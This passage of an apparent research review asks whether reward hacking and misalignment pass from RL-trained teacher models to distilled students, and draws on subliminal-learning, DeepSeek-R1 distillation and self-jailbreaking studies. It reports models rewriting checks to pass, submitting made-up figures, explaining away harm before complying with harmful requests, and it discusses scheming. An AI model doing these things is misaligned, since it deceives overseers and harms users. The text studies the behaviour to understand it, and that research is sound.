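The second row is the most important, but it is ambiguous because changing the model family brings back differences between base models. Dubiński and colleagues show one way to check whether a student from another family is simply unable to learn the trait. Their Nemotron student learned nothing about counting letters from the Qwen teacher's ordinary answers, scoring 9.5% against 9.3% for its control. Nemotron reached 80.9% when they trained it on letter counting directly, so inability was not the reason. Researchers could likewise fine-tune the second family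 on openly labelled hacks to confirm that it can learn to hack from examples. They could also train both families on an honest RL teacher's outputs, then compare how much the hacking teacher adds in each.

Another approach keeps the model family fixed and removes all visible hacking from the training data. The RL-trained teacher would write number sequences, and a fresh copy of its starting model would train on them. If this student hacked more than one trained on numbers from an RL teacher that never learned to hack, hidden content would be enough to pass on some of the tendency. A null result would be less informative, because real trajectories could carry a hidden signal that the numbers lack. In the theorem, how far the student moves toward the teacher depends on how much the teacher's outputs on the training prompts changed, and learning to hack probably changes programming answers more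 than lists of numbers.

Researchers can also repeat the distillation while training all of the student's weights instead of using LoRA. Blank and colleagues found no subliminal transfer under full fine-tuning, so if the student still learned to hack, the cause would more likely be visible content in the data. But they studied animal preferences, and a tendency to hack may transfer differently.

### Teachers trained by RL

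Nobody appears to have tested whether a goal that a model acquired through RL can pass to a student in this way. Cloud and colleagues used prompted and fine-tuned teachers, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that later work has often used prompted ones. The theorem does not strictly apply to prompted teachers, because a prompt leaves the teacher's weights unchanged. RL changes the weights, so it seems to fit the theorem more closely.

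The chess teacher is a partial exception, because Dubiński and colleagues found its steering vector through an evolutionary search that favoured vectors with high reward. However, the reward depended on the severity of the hacking as well as on winning, so the search selected directly for hacking. It also changed only one vector, and Blank and colleagues found that students copy this kind of change most easily. RL on all of a model's weights may produce a tendency that no single vector captures. The letter-counting and French results suggest that a student could still pick up some of that tendency, but less than the teacher has.

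RL can also carry hidden signals when a language model does the scoring. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small student models write invented syllables or numbers and rewarded them with scores from a judge that preferred one animal to another. Each student saw only its own text and the scores. In 17 of 46 valid versions of the experiment, the student's preference moved detectably towards the judge's. The shifts were small, typically changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%. They detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family.

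A teacher that misbehaves after RL with a model as judge might have picked up the judge's disposition, and someone using the three-model test would then wrongly attribute the misbehavior to optimizing for reward. A program that runs tests has no disposition to pass on, which is a reason to use RL environments scored by a program, like the LeetCode one, to look for the cause of misalignment.

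## Released distilled reasoners and small-data reasoning fine-tunes

Many open models learned to reason by imitating a model trained with RL. The best known are the six distilled models that DeepSeek released with R1. These models show what imitation does and doesn't copy from a reasoner, at a larger scale than any controlled experiment, though nobody built them to test where misalignment comes from and they don't start from their teacher's weights. Researchers have also measured how readily some of them comply with harmful requests.

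### How much skill imitation copies

DeepSeek compared RL with distillation on one base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. It trained one copy by RL for over 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science problems, and fine-tuned another on the same roughly 800,000 samples it used for its other distilled models. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the fine-tuned copy did better on every benchmark.

Hu, Lu and colleagues got a similar result with far less data. They had R1 attempt each of the 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 once, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the solutions, including the 15% or so that were wrong. They compared the resulting model with three open models that other groups had trained from the same base with RL. The last two rows of the table come from *DeepSeek-R1*, which used different sampling settings, so those rows are best compared with each other.

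| Model | Training after Qwen2.5-32B | 2024 AIME | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 16.8% | 34.9% |
| SimpleRL-32B | RL on 8,000 problems | 27.3% | 48.4% |
| ORZ-32B | RL on 57,000 problems | 41.9% | 57.7% |
| DAPO-32B | RL on 17,000 problems | 50.6% | 48.7% |
| Student of R1 | SFT on 920 solutions | 61.2% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Zero | RL for over 10,000 steps | 47.0% | 55.0% |
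| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | SFT on about 800,000 samples | 72.6% | 62.1% |

Even 100 of R1's solutions were enough for a student to beat all three open RL-trained models on the 2025 AIME.

These results don't show that imitation is generally better than RL. R1 has 671 billion parameters, about 20 times as many as its students here, and its own skill came largely from RL.

For the three-model test, the results suggest that a student of this size is probably capable enough to do what its teacher does, at least in mathematics. This is less certain for smaller students. R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, while DeepSeek's students ranged from 72.6% down to 28.9% for the smallest, which has 1.5 billion parameters. If that student never cheated on a hard task, lack of skill would be an obvious explanation.

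### Where the style came from

Fine-tuning on R1's outputs also gave a student model R1's style, which its base model lacked. Hu, Lu and colleagues counted words in solutions to the 2024 AIME and found that their student often wrote "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively", as R1 does. DAPO-32B, which was trained with RL, almost never used such words. It worked through problems step by step in much the same style as the base model, which suggests that RL mostly adjusted habits the base model already had.

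To test how much the style mattered, the researchers blocked the student from writing these words. Its score on the 2024 AIME fell from 61.2% to 50.3%, still about as good as DAPO-32B. They conclude that the student had learned more than vocabulary, in particular the habits of trying several approaches and monitoring its own progress.

However, some of what other models learn from R1's outputs did not come from its RL. Before this RL, DeepSeek had people rewrite some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational style, used a language model to rewrite more in the same way, and fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on thousands of the results. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the model's vivid, first-person reasoning mainly to these design choices. RL also contributed something, because R1-Zero began to use "wait" much more often late in training without any such fine-tuning.

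Misbehaviour in a student of R1, such as cheating, could likewise come from R1's RL, from the rewritten reasoning, or from pretraining. R1-Zero would be a better teacher for the three-model test, because RL was the only training it had after pretraining.

### Long reasoning at the wrong times

R1's students match the overall length of its reasoning better than they match which problems it reasons about at length. In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on arithmetic, logic and everyday causal judgement. The models were R1, DeepSeek-V3, R1's six students, and six instruction-tuned models from the same families as the students. For each model, the researchers measured how closely the length of its reasoning followed the time people needed to solve the same problems.

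| Models | Average correlation with human time | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0.64 | 97.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.56 | 95.9% |
| Six instruction-tuned models | 0.53 | 85.7% |
| Six students of R1 | 0.34 | 90.0% |

The students got more answers right than the instruction-tuned models and wrote about as much reasoning as R1, but they were much worse at reserving long reasoning for the problems that people found hard. Across problems, the correlation between a student's reasoning length and R1's was only 0.32 on average.

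Hu, Peng and colleagues also report that students multiply the length of their reasoning by about 2.44, however hard the problem is. This figure is less convincing than the correlations because it comes from comparing the average number of tokens per correct answer in students and instruction-tuned models, and an average can't show how length varies from one problem to the next.

The paper concludes that the ability to match effort to difficulty emerges from RL and that imitation destroys it. The claim about imitation assumes that the students started from the instruction-tuned models that were tested. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, only the largest Llama student did. The other five started from models that had not been instruction-tuned, so they may never have had the ability they supposedly lost. The claim about RL is also uncertain because the comparison includes no small model trained to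 reason by RL, so the gap between R1 and its students could partly be due to the students' smaller size.

The proposed mechanism also needs some correction. Hu, Peng and colleagues point out that SFT weights every token equally, so a student can't learn which steps of a long solution were useful. But GRPO also gives every token in an answer the same credit. Unlike SFT, it favours a short answer that succeeds over a long one that fails. DeepSeek's students trained only on correct reasoning samples, so they had no examples of long reasoning that failed.

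### What partial copying means for a null result

Cheating often depends on the kind of judgement that these students copied badly. In the Countdown-Code experiment, o4-mini rewrote the check when it couldn't find a solution. A student must recognize when it is stuck to copy this behaviour properly. A student that has learned only what such reasoning looks like may cheat at the wrong times, or not at all.

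Suppose half of a teacher's tasks are solvable and half are not. The teacher never cheats on the solvable tasks and cheats on 60% of the others, so 30% of its trajectories show cheating. A student that learns how often to cheat, but not when, will cheat on 30% of both kinds. Researchers who test only unsolvable tasks will see the student cheat half as often as its teacher, and may attribute the difference to the lack of a reward in the student's training. If they test only solvable tasks, they will see cheating that the teacher never showed, and may suspect that fine-tuning damaged the student. This hypothetical example shows why the test should include both kinds of task.

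A null result therefore needs a baseline. Researchers could measure how well the student copies the teacher's harmless behaviour that also depends on the situation, such as rechecking its work, changing its approach or admitting that it has no answer. If the student copies most of this behaviour but never cheats, that supports the pressure explanation. If it copies little of it, the imitation was poor in general, and researchers can conclude little about cheating in particular.

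Someone who favours the pressure explanation could reply that it predicts poor copying. If only RL can teach a model to judge when it is stuck, then cheating that relies on this judgement also needs RL. That may be right, but it would make distillation less attractive as a safety measure. The student would be honest because it lacked the skill, and it might start to cheat once it acquired that skill another way.

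More data helped the students that Hou and colleagues trained, but it may not solve the problem. DeepSeek trained each of its students on about 800,000 samples, and they still matched effort to difficulty poorly, though the samples came from an unrelated model.

### Datasets of a thousand examples

Two projects from 2025, s1 (Muennighoff et al.) and LIMO (Ye et al.), showed how little text a reasoning fine-tune needs. Each fine-tuned a Qwen2.5-Instruct model on about a thousand carefully selected problems with worked solutions. A revised version of s1, called s1.1, keeps the same questions but takes its reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. It comes in several sizes, including 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

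Such a dataset is useful because people can read all of it. If its solutions were as long as DeepSeek's mathematics samples, which average about 6,100 tokens, one person would need roughly 300 hours to read them, and a small team could finish in a couple of weeks. DeepSeek's full set of 800,000 samples would take over 200,000 hours. When a student trained on the small set misbehaves, researchers can check whether any example shows that behaviour instead of relying on a filter. They can also rewrite suspicious examples by hand and repeat the training with little compute.

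Starting from Qwen2.5-Instruct also helps. It already refuses most harmful requests, so researchers can measure how fine-tuning changed that behavior. They can't do that with a student that started from a base model, which had no refusal training to lose.

These models have drawbacks as substitutes for the student in the three-model test. Their developers chose good solutions to problems that offer few opportunities to cheat, so there may be no bad behavior to inherit. A thousand examples may also be too few to pass on a weak tendency. Finally, a student built on an instruction-tuned model is not free of RL, even if its latest training involved no reward. Hu, Lu and colleagues note that Qwen2.5-Instruct models have typically been through RL already, so they used the base model in their own experiment.

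### Self-jailbreaking

People "jailbreak" a model by wording a harmful request so that the model complies, for example by claiming to need the information for research. Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found that reasoning models can produce such excuses themselves. After training only on mathematics, programming or similar problems, a model given a plainly harmful request would often note that it was harmful, assume an innocent purpose that the user had not stated, and then help.

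They tested nine reasoning models on 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. The models included three sizes of s1.1, two models distilled from R1, and models from Microsoft and Nvidia. GPT-5 rated the harmfulness of each final answer from 1 to 5, and anything above 1 counted as harmful. The comparison models without reasoning training gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time, and the reasoning models 60% to 95% of the time. In roughly 20% to 60% of those cases, the reasoning included at least one sentence that gave a reason to dismiss the harm.

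GPT-5 seems to detect such sentences reliably. In 250 examples that the researchers labelled by hand, it found 93% of the cases they had marked, with few false alarms. The exact rates of harmful answers are less certain, because a rating of 2 covers answers that are mostly unhelpful. The researchers limited the models to 500 tokens of reasoning, far fewer than these models usually write. A longer limit might have led to more refusals or more excuses.

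The models could still recognize harmful requests. In over 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the reasoning correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. When the researchers asked three of the reasoning models whether the requests were safe, the models labelled 95% to 99% of them unsafe.

### Evidence from inside the model

Yong and Bach examined the internal activations of the 7-billion-parameter s1.1 to see what had changed. They used instructions to make its starting model comply or refuse, and took the difference in activations as a direction for compliance. They found a direction for perceived harmfulness in a similar way, then measured how far each sentence of s1.1's reasoning moved its activations along both directions.

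Sentences that explained the harm away raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered the perceived harmfulness score by 2.9. To test whether other kinds of sentence would have had the same effect at that point in the reasoning, the researchers had the model rewrite each one until GPT-5 no longer flagged it. The replacements changed the compliance score by only −0.2 and the perceived harmfulness score by 0.1. When the researchers kept the original sentences and artificially raised perceived harmfulness after them, the model refused more often.

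This is good evidence that the excuses affect the model's decision, but three other results in the study suggest that they are not the main reason for the harmful answers.

- The compliance score of s1.1 was already far above its starting model's at the end of the prompt, before it had written any reasoning.
- Many of the harmful answers followed reasoning with no such excuse in it.
- Adding 50 examples of reasoning about safety to the thousand in s1.1's training set cut its rate of harmful answers from 80.2% to 4.9%. But about 37% of the safe answers from this version still came after reasoning that contained an excuse.

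Most likely, reasoning training weakens a model's tendency to refuse, and long reasoning then gives the model more chances to abandon what is left of that tendency. This fits earlier work, cited by Yong and Bach, in which forcing reasoning models to answer without thinking made them substantially safer. Yong and Bach contrast self-jailbreaking with forgetting because the models still recognize harm. But a model can still recognize harmful requests after losing much of its ability to refuse them.

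### Whether the excuses came from the training text

The s1.1 dataset is small enough to search for the source of the excuses. Yong and Bach found in it none of the phrases common in self-jailbreaking, such as "maybe the user" or "hypothetical". None of its examples visibly taught the model to excuse a harmful request.

The student could still have learned a more general habit from the text. Solutions in R1's style repeatedly reconsider the question, and when one reading leads nowhere, the next sentence often begins with "maybe" or "alternatively" and tries another. Applied to a harmful request, the same habit would produce an innocent reading of it. This is speculation, but it is easy to test with a dataset of only a thousand examples. Researchers could rewrite the solutions to reach the same answers without reinterpreting the question, train a second student on them, and count the excuses.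 If the excuses disappeared, that would suggest they came from the habit of reinterpreting questions rather than from bad conduct in the original data.

UniReason, one of the nine models, also explained harm away and complied, although a separate group had trained it from Qwen3-14B using only RL on about 47,000 mathematics problems. It had no teacher's solutions to copy during that training, which suggests that imitation isn't necessary for this behavior. A model from Nvidia appears to be a second example of RL alone, but its developers started from a model already distilled from R1.

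s1.1 acquired the behaviour from SFT and UniReason acquired it from RL, so neither method is necessary to produce it. Neither model trained on harmful content, but both trained on reasoning problems with nothing to maintain their refusals. A student of a reward-hacking teacher might well become more compliant for the same reason, so greater compliance alone would not show that it had inherited anything from its teacher.

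### Inherited misbehaviour or lost refusals

According to earlier studies that Yong and Bach cite, harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals in ordinary chat models too, probably because it alters the parts of the network that produce refusals. So when a distilled model is less safe than its starting model, the fine-tuning itself is the first explanation to consider.

Some of the models distilled from R1 may not have refused harmful requests even before distillation. DeepSeek made the two that Yong and Bach tested from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, neither of which had been instruction-tuned. A base model without safety training is unlikely to refuse over 95% of harmful requests, so the low compliance rate before training probably comes from related instruction-tuned models. The comparison shows that the distilled models are less safe than the instruction-tuned ones, but not that distillation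 caused the difference. The result for s1.1 is easier to interpret because s1.1 was trained from Qwen2.5-Instruct.

R1 is itself fairly permissive, so models fine-tuned on its outputs could plausibly inherit that permissiveness. DeepSeek tested R1 and V3, which share a base model, on 1,120 safety questions with the external filters of its online service switched off.

| Share of unsafe answers | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
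|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 20.3% | 19.7% |
| Illegal activity | 17.3% | 28.9% |
| Harm to people | 17.5% | 32.5% |
| All questions | 17.6% | 25.2% |
| All questions, with jailbreaks added | 36.4% | 85.9% |

These figures describe the finished R1, but DeepSeek sampled the students' reasoning data before R1's second stage of RL. The students therefore imitated a version that had not had R1's safety training either.

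Grading can also create a difference. On HarmBench, another safety benchmark, R1 scored 35.0 out of 100 when graders read its reasoning and 58.0 when they read only its answers, compared with 67.0 for V3. DeepSeek attributes part of R1's poor result to requests for copyrighted text such as song lyrics. Grading one model's reasoning but not the other's could produce a large gap between two models that give equally safe answers.

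Several comparisons would help to show whether a student inherited misalignment from its teacher or lost refusals. The simplest is to test the exact model that the student started from. This rules out differences that existed before distillation, but it can't separate the teacher's influence from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

That requires a second student with the same starting weights and questions, but with solutions of similar length from a safer teacher. The teacher swaps on blackmail used this design. The two versions of s1 come close to it, because the original learned from a Gemini model's reasoning and s1.1 learned from R1's. If s1.1 complied with many more harmful requests than s1, R1's solutions would be the likely reason. Both teachers are reasoning models, so this comparison would show the influence of the teacher but not of RL.

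Researchers could also restore the refusals before testing for cheating. They would add the same 50 safety examples to every student's training data and confirm that all the students refuse harmful requests again. Any remaining difference between the students would be hard to explain by lost refusals, but the added examples could also hide a tendency that a student inherited.

It also helps to choose tests that don't involve refusal, such as whether a model fakes an accuracy figure in an ordinary programming task. Such tests still need a check on the model's skill.

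### Compliance and scheming

Compliance with harmful requests is easy to measure, because it takes only a list of requests and a judge. Researchers measure scheming much less often, because testing for it requires a situation in which the model could pursue a goal of its own and hide that it is doing so, and some way to tell deliberate deception from a mistake.

A model that self-jailbreaks does what its user asked and writes its excuse openly in its reasoning, whereas a scheming model works against the people in charge of it and hides that it is doing so. Greater compliance could even reduce some kinds of cheating, since a more obedient model may be more likely to follow an instruction not to touch the tests. The rate of harmful compliance in distilled models, whether high or low, is therefore poor evidence about whether scheming passes from teacher to student.

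R1-Zero mentioned time constraints before it submitted made-up figures, and s1.1 mentions an imagined innocent purpose before it helps with something harmful. In both cases, the reasoning acknowledges a problem and then gives a reason to go ahead. If this is a single habit, s1.1 should cheat more than Qwen2.5-Instruct does on a programming task that it can't solve honestly. If s1.1 complies with far more harmful requests but cheats no more often, the habit is probably confined to requests from users.

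R1's students are poorly suited to such tests. Nearly all of their training samples were single exchanges, and DeepSeek expects this to limit R1's own ability in longer conversations. R1 also couldn't use tools such as search engines or calculators. Tests of scheming and reward hacking often require a model to read files, run commands and react to the results over many steps. A student of R1 might pass them only because it can't do these things well enough to misbehave.

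At least three open models trained by RL and one student of R1 start from the weights of Qwen2.5-32B. As an inexpensive first step, researchers could run them on Thaman's tasks or simpler ones. If the RL-trained models took shortcuts and the student did not, that would be evidence for the pressure explanation, but only weak evidence, because the student learned from R1's solutions rather than those of the RL-trained models, and R1 may rarely take shortcuts in the kind of mathematics problem it was solving. For the three-model test, researchers would need to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B on trajectories from an RL-trained model in this group that does cheat.
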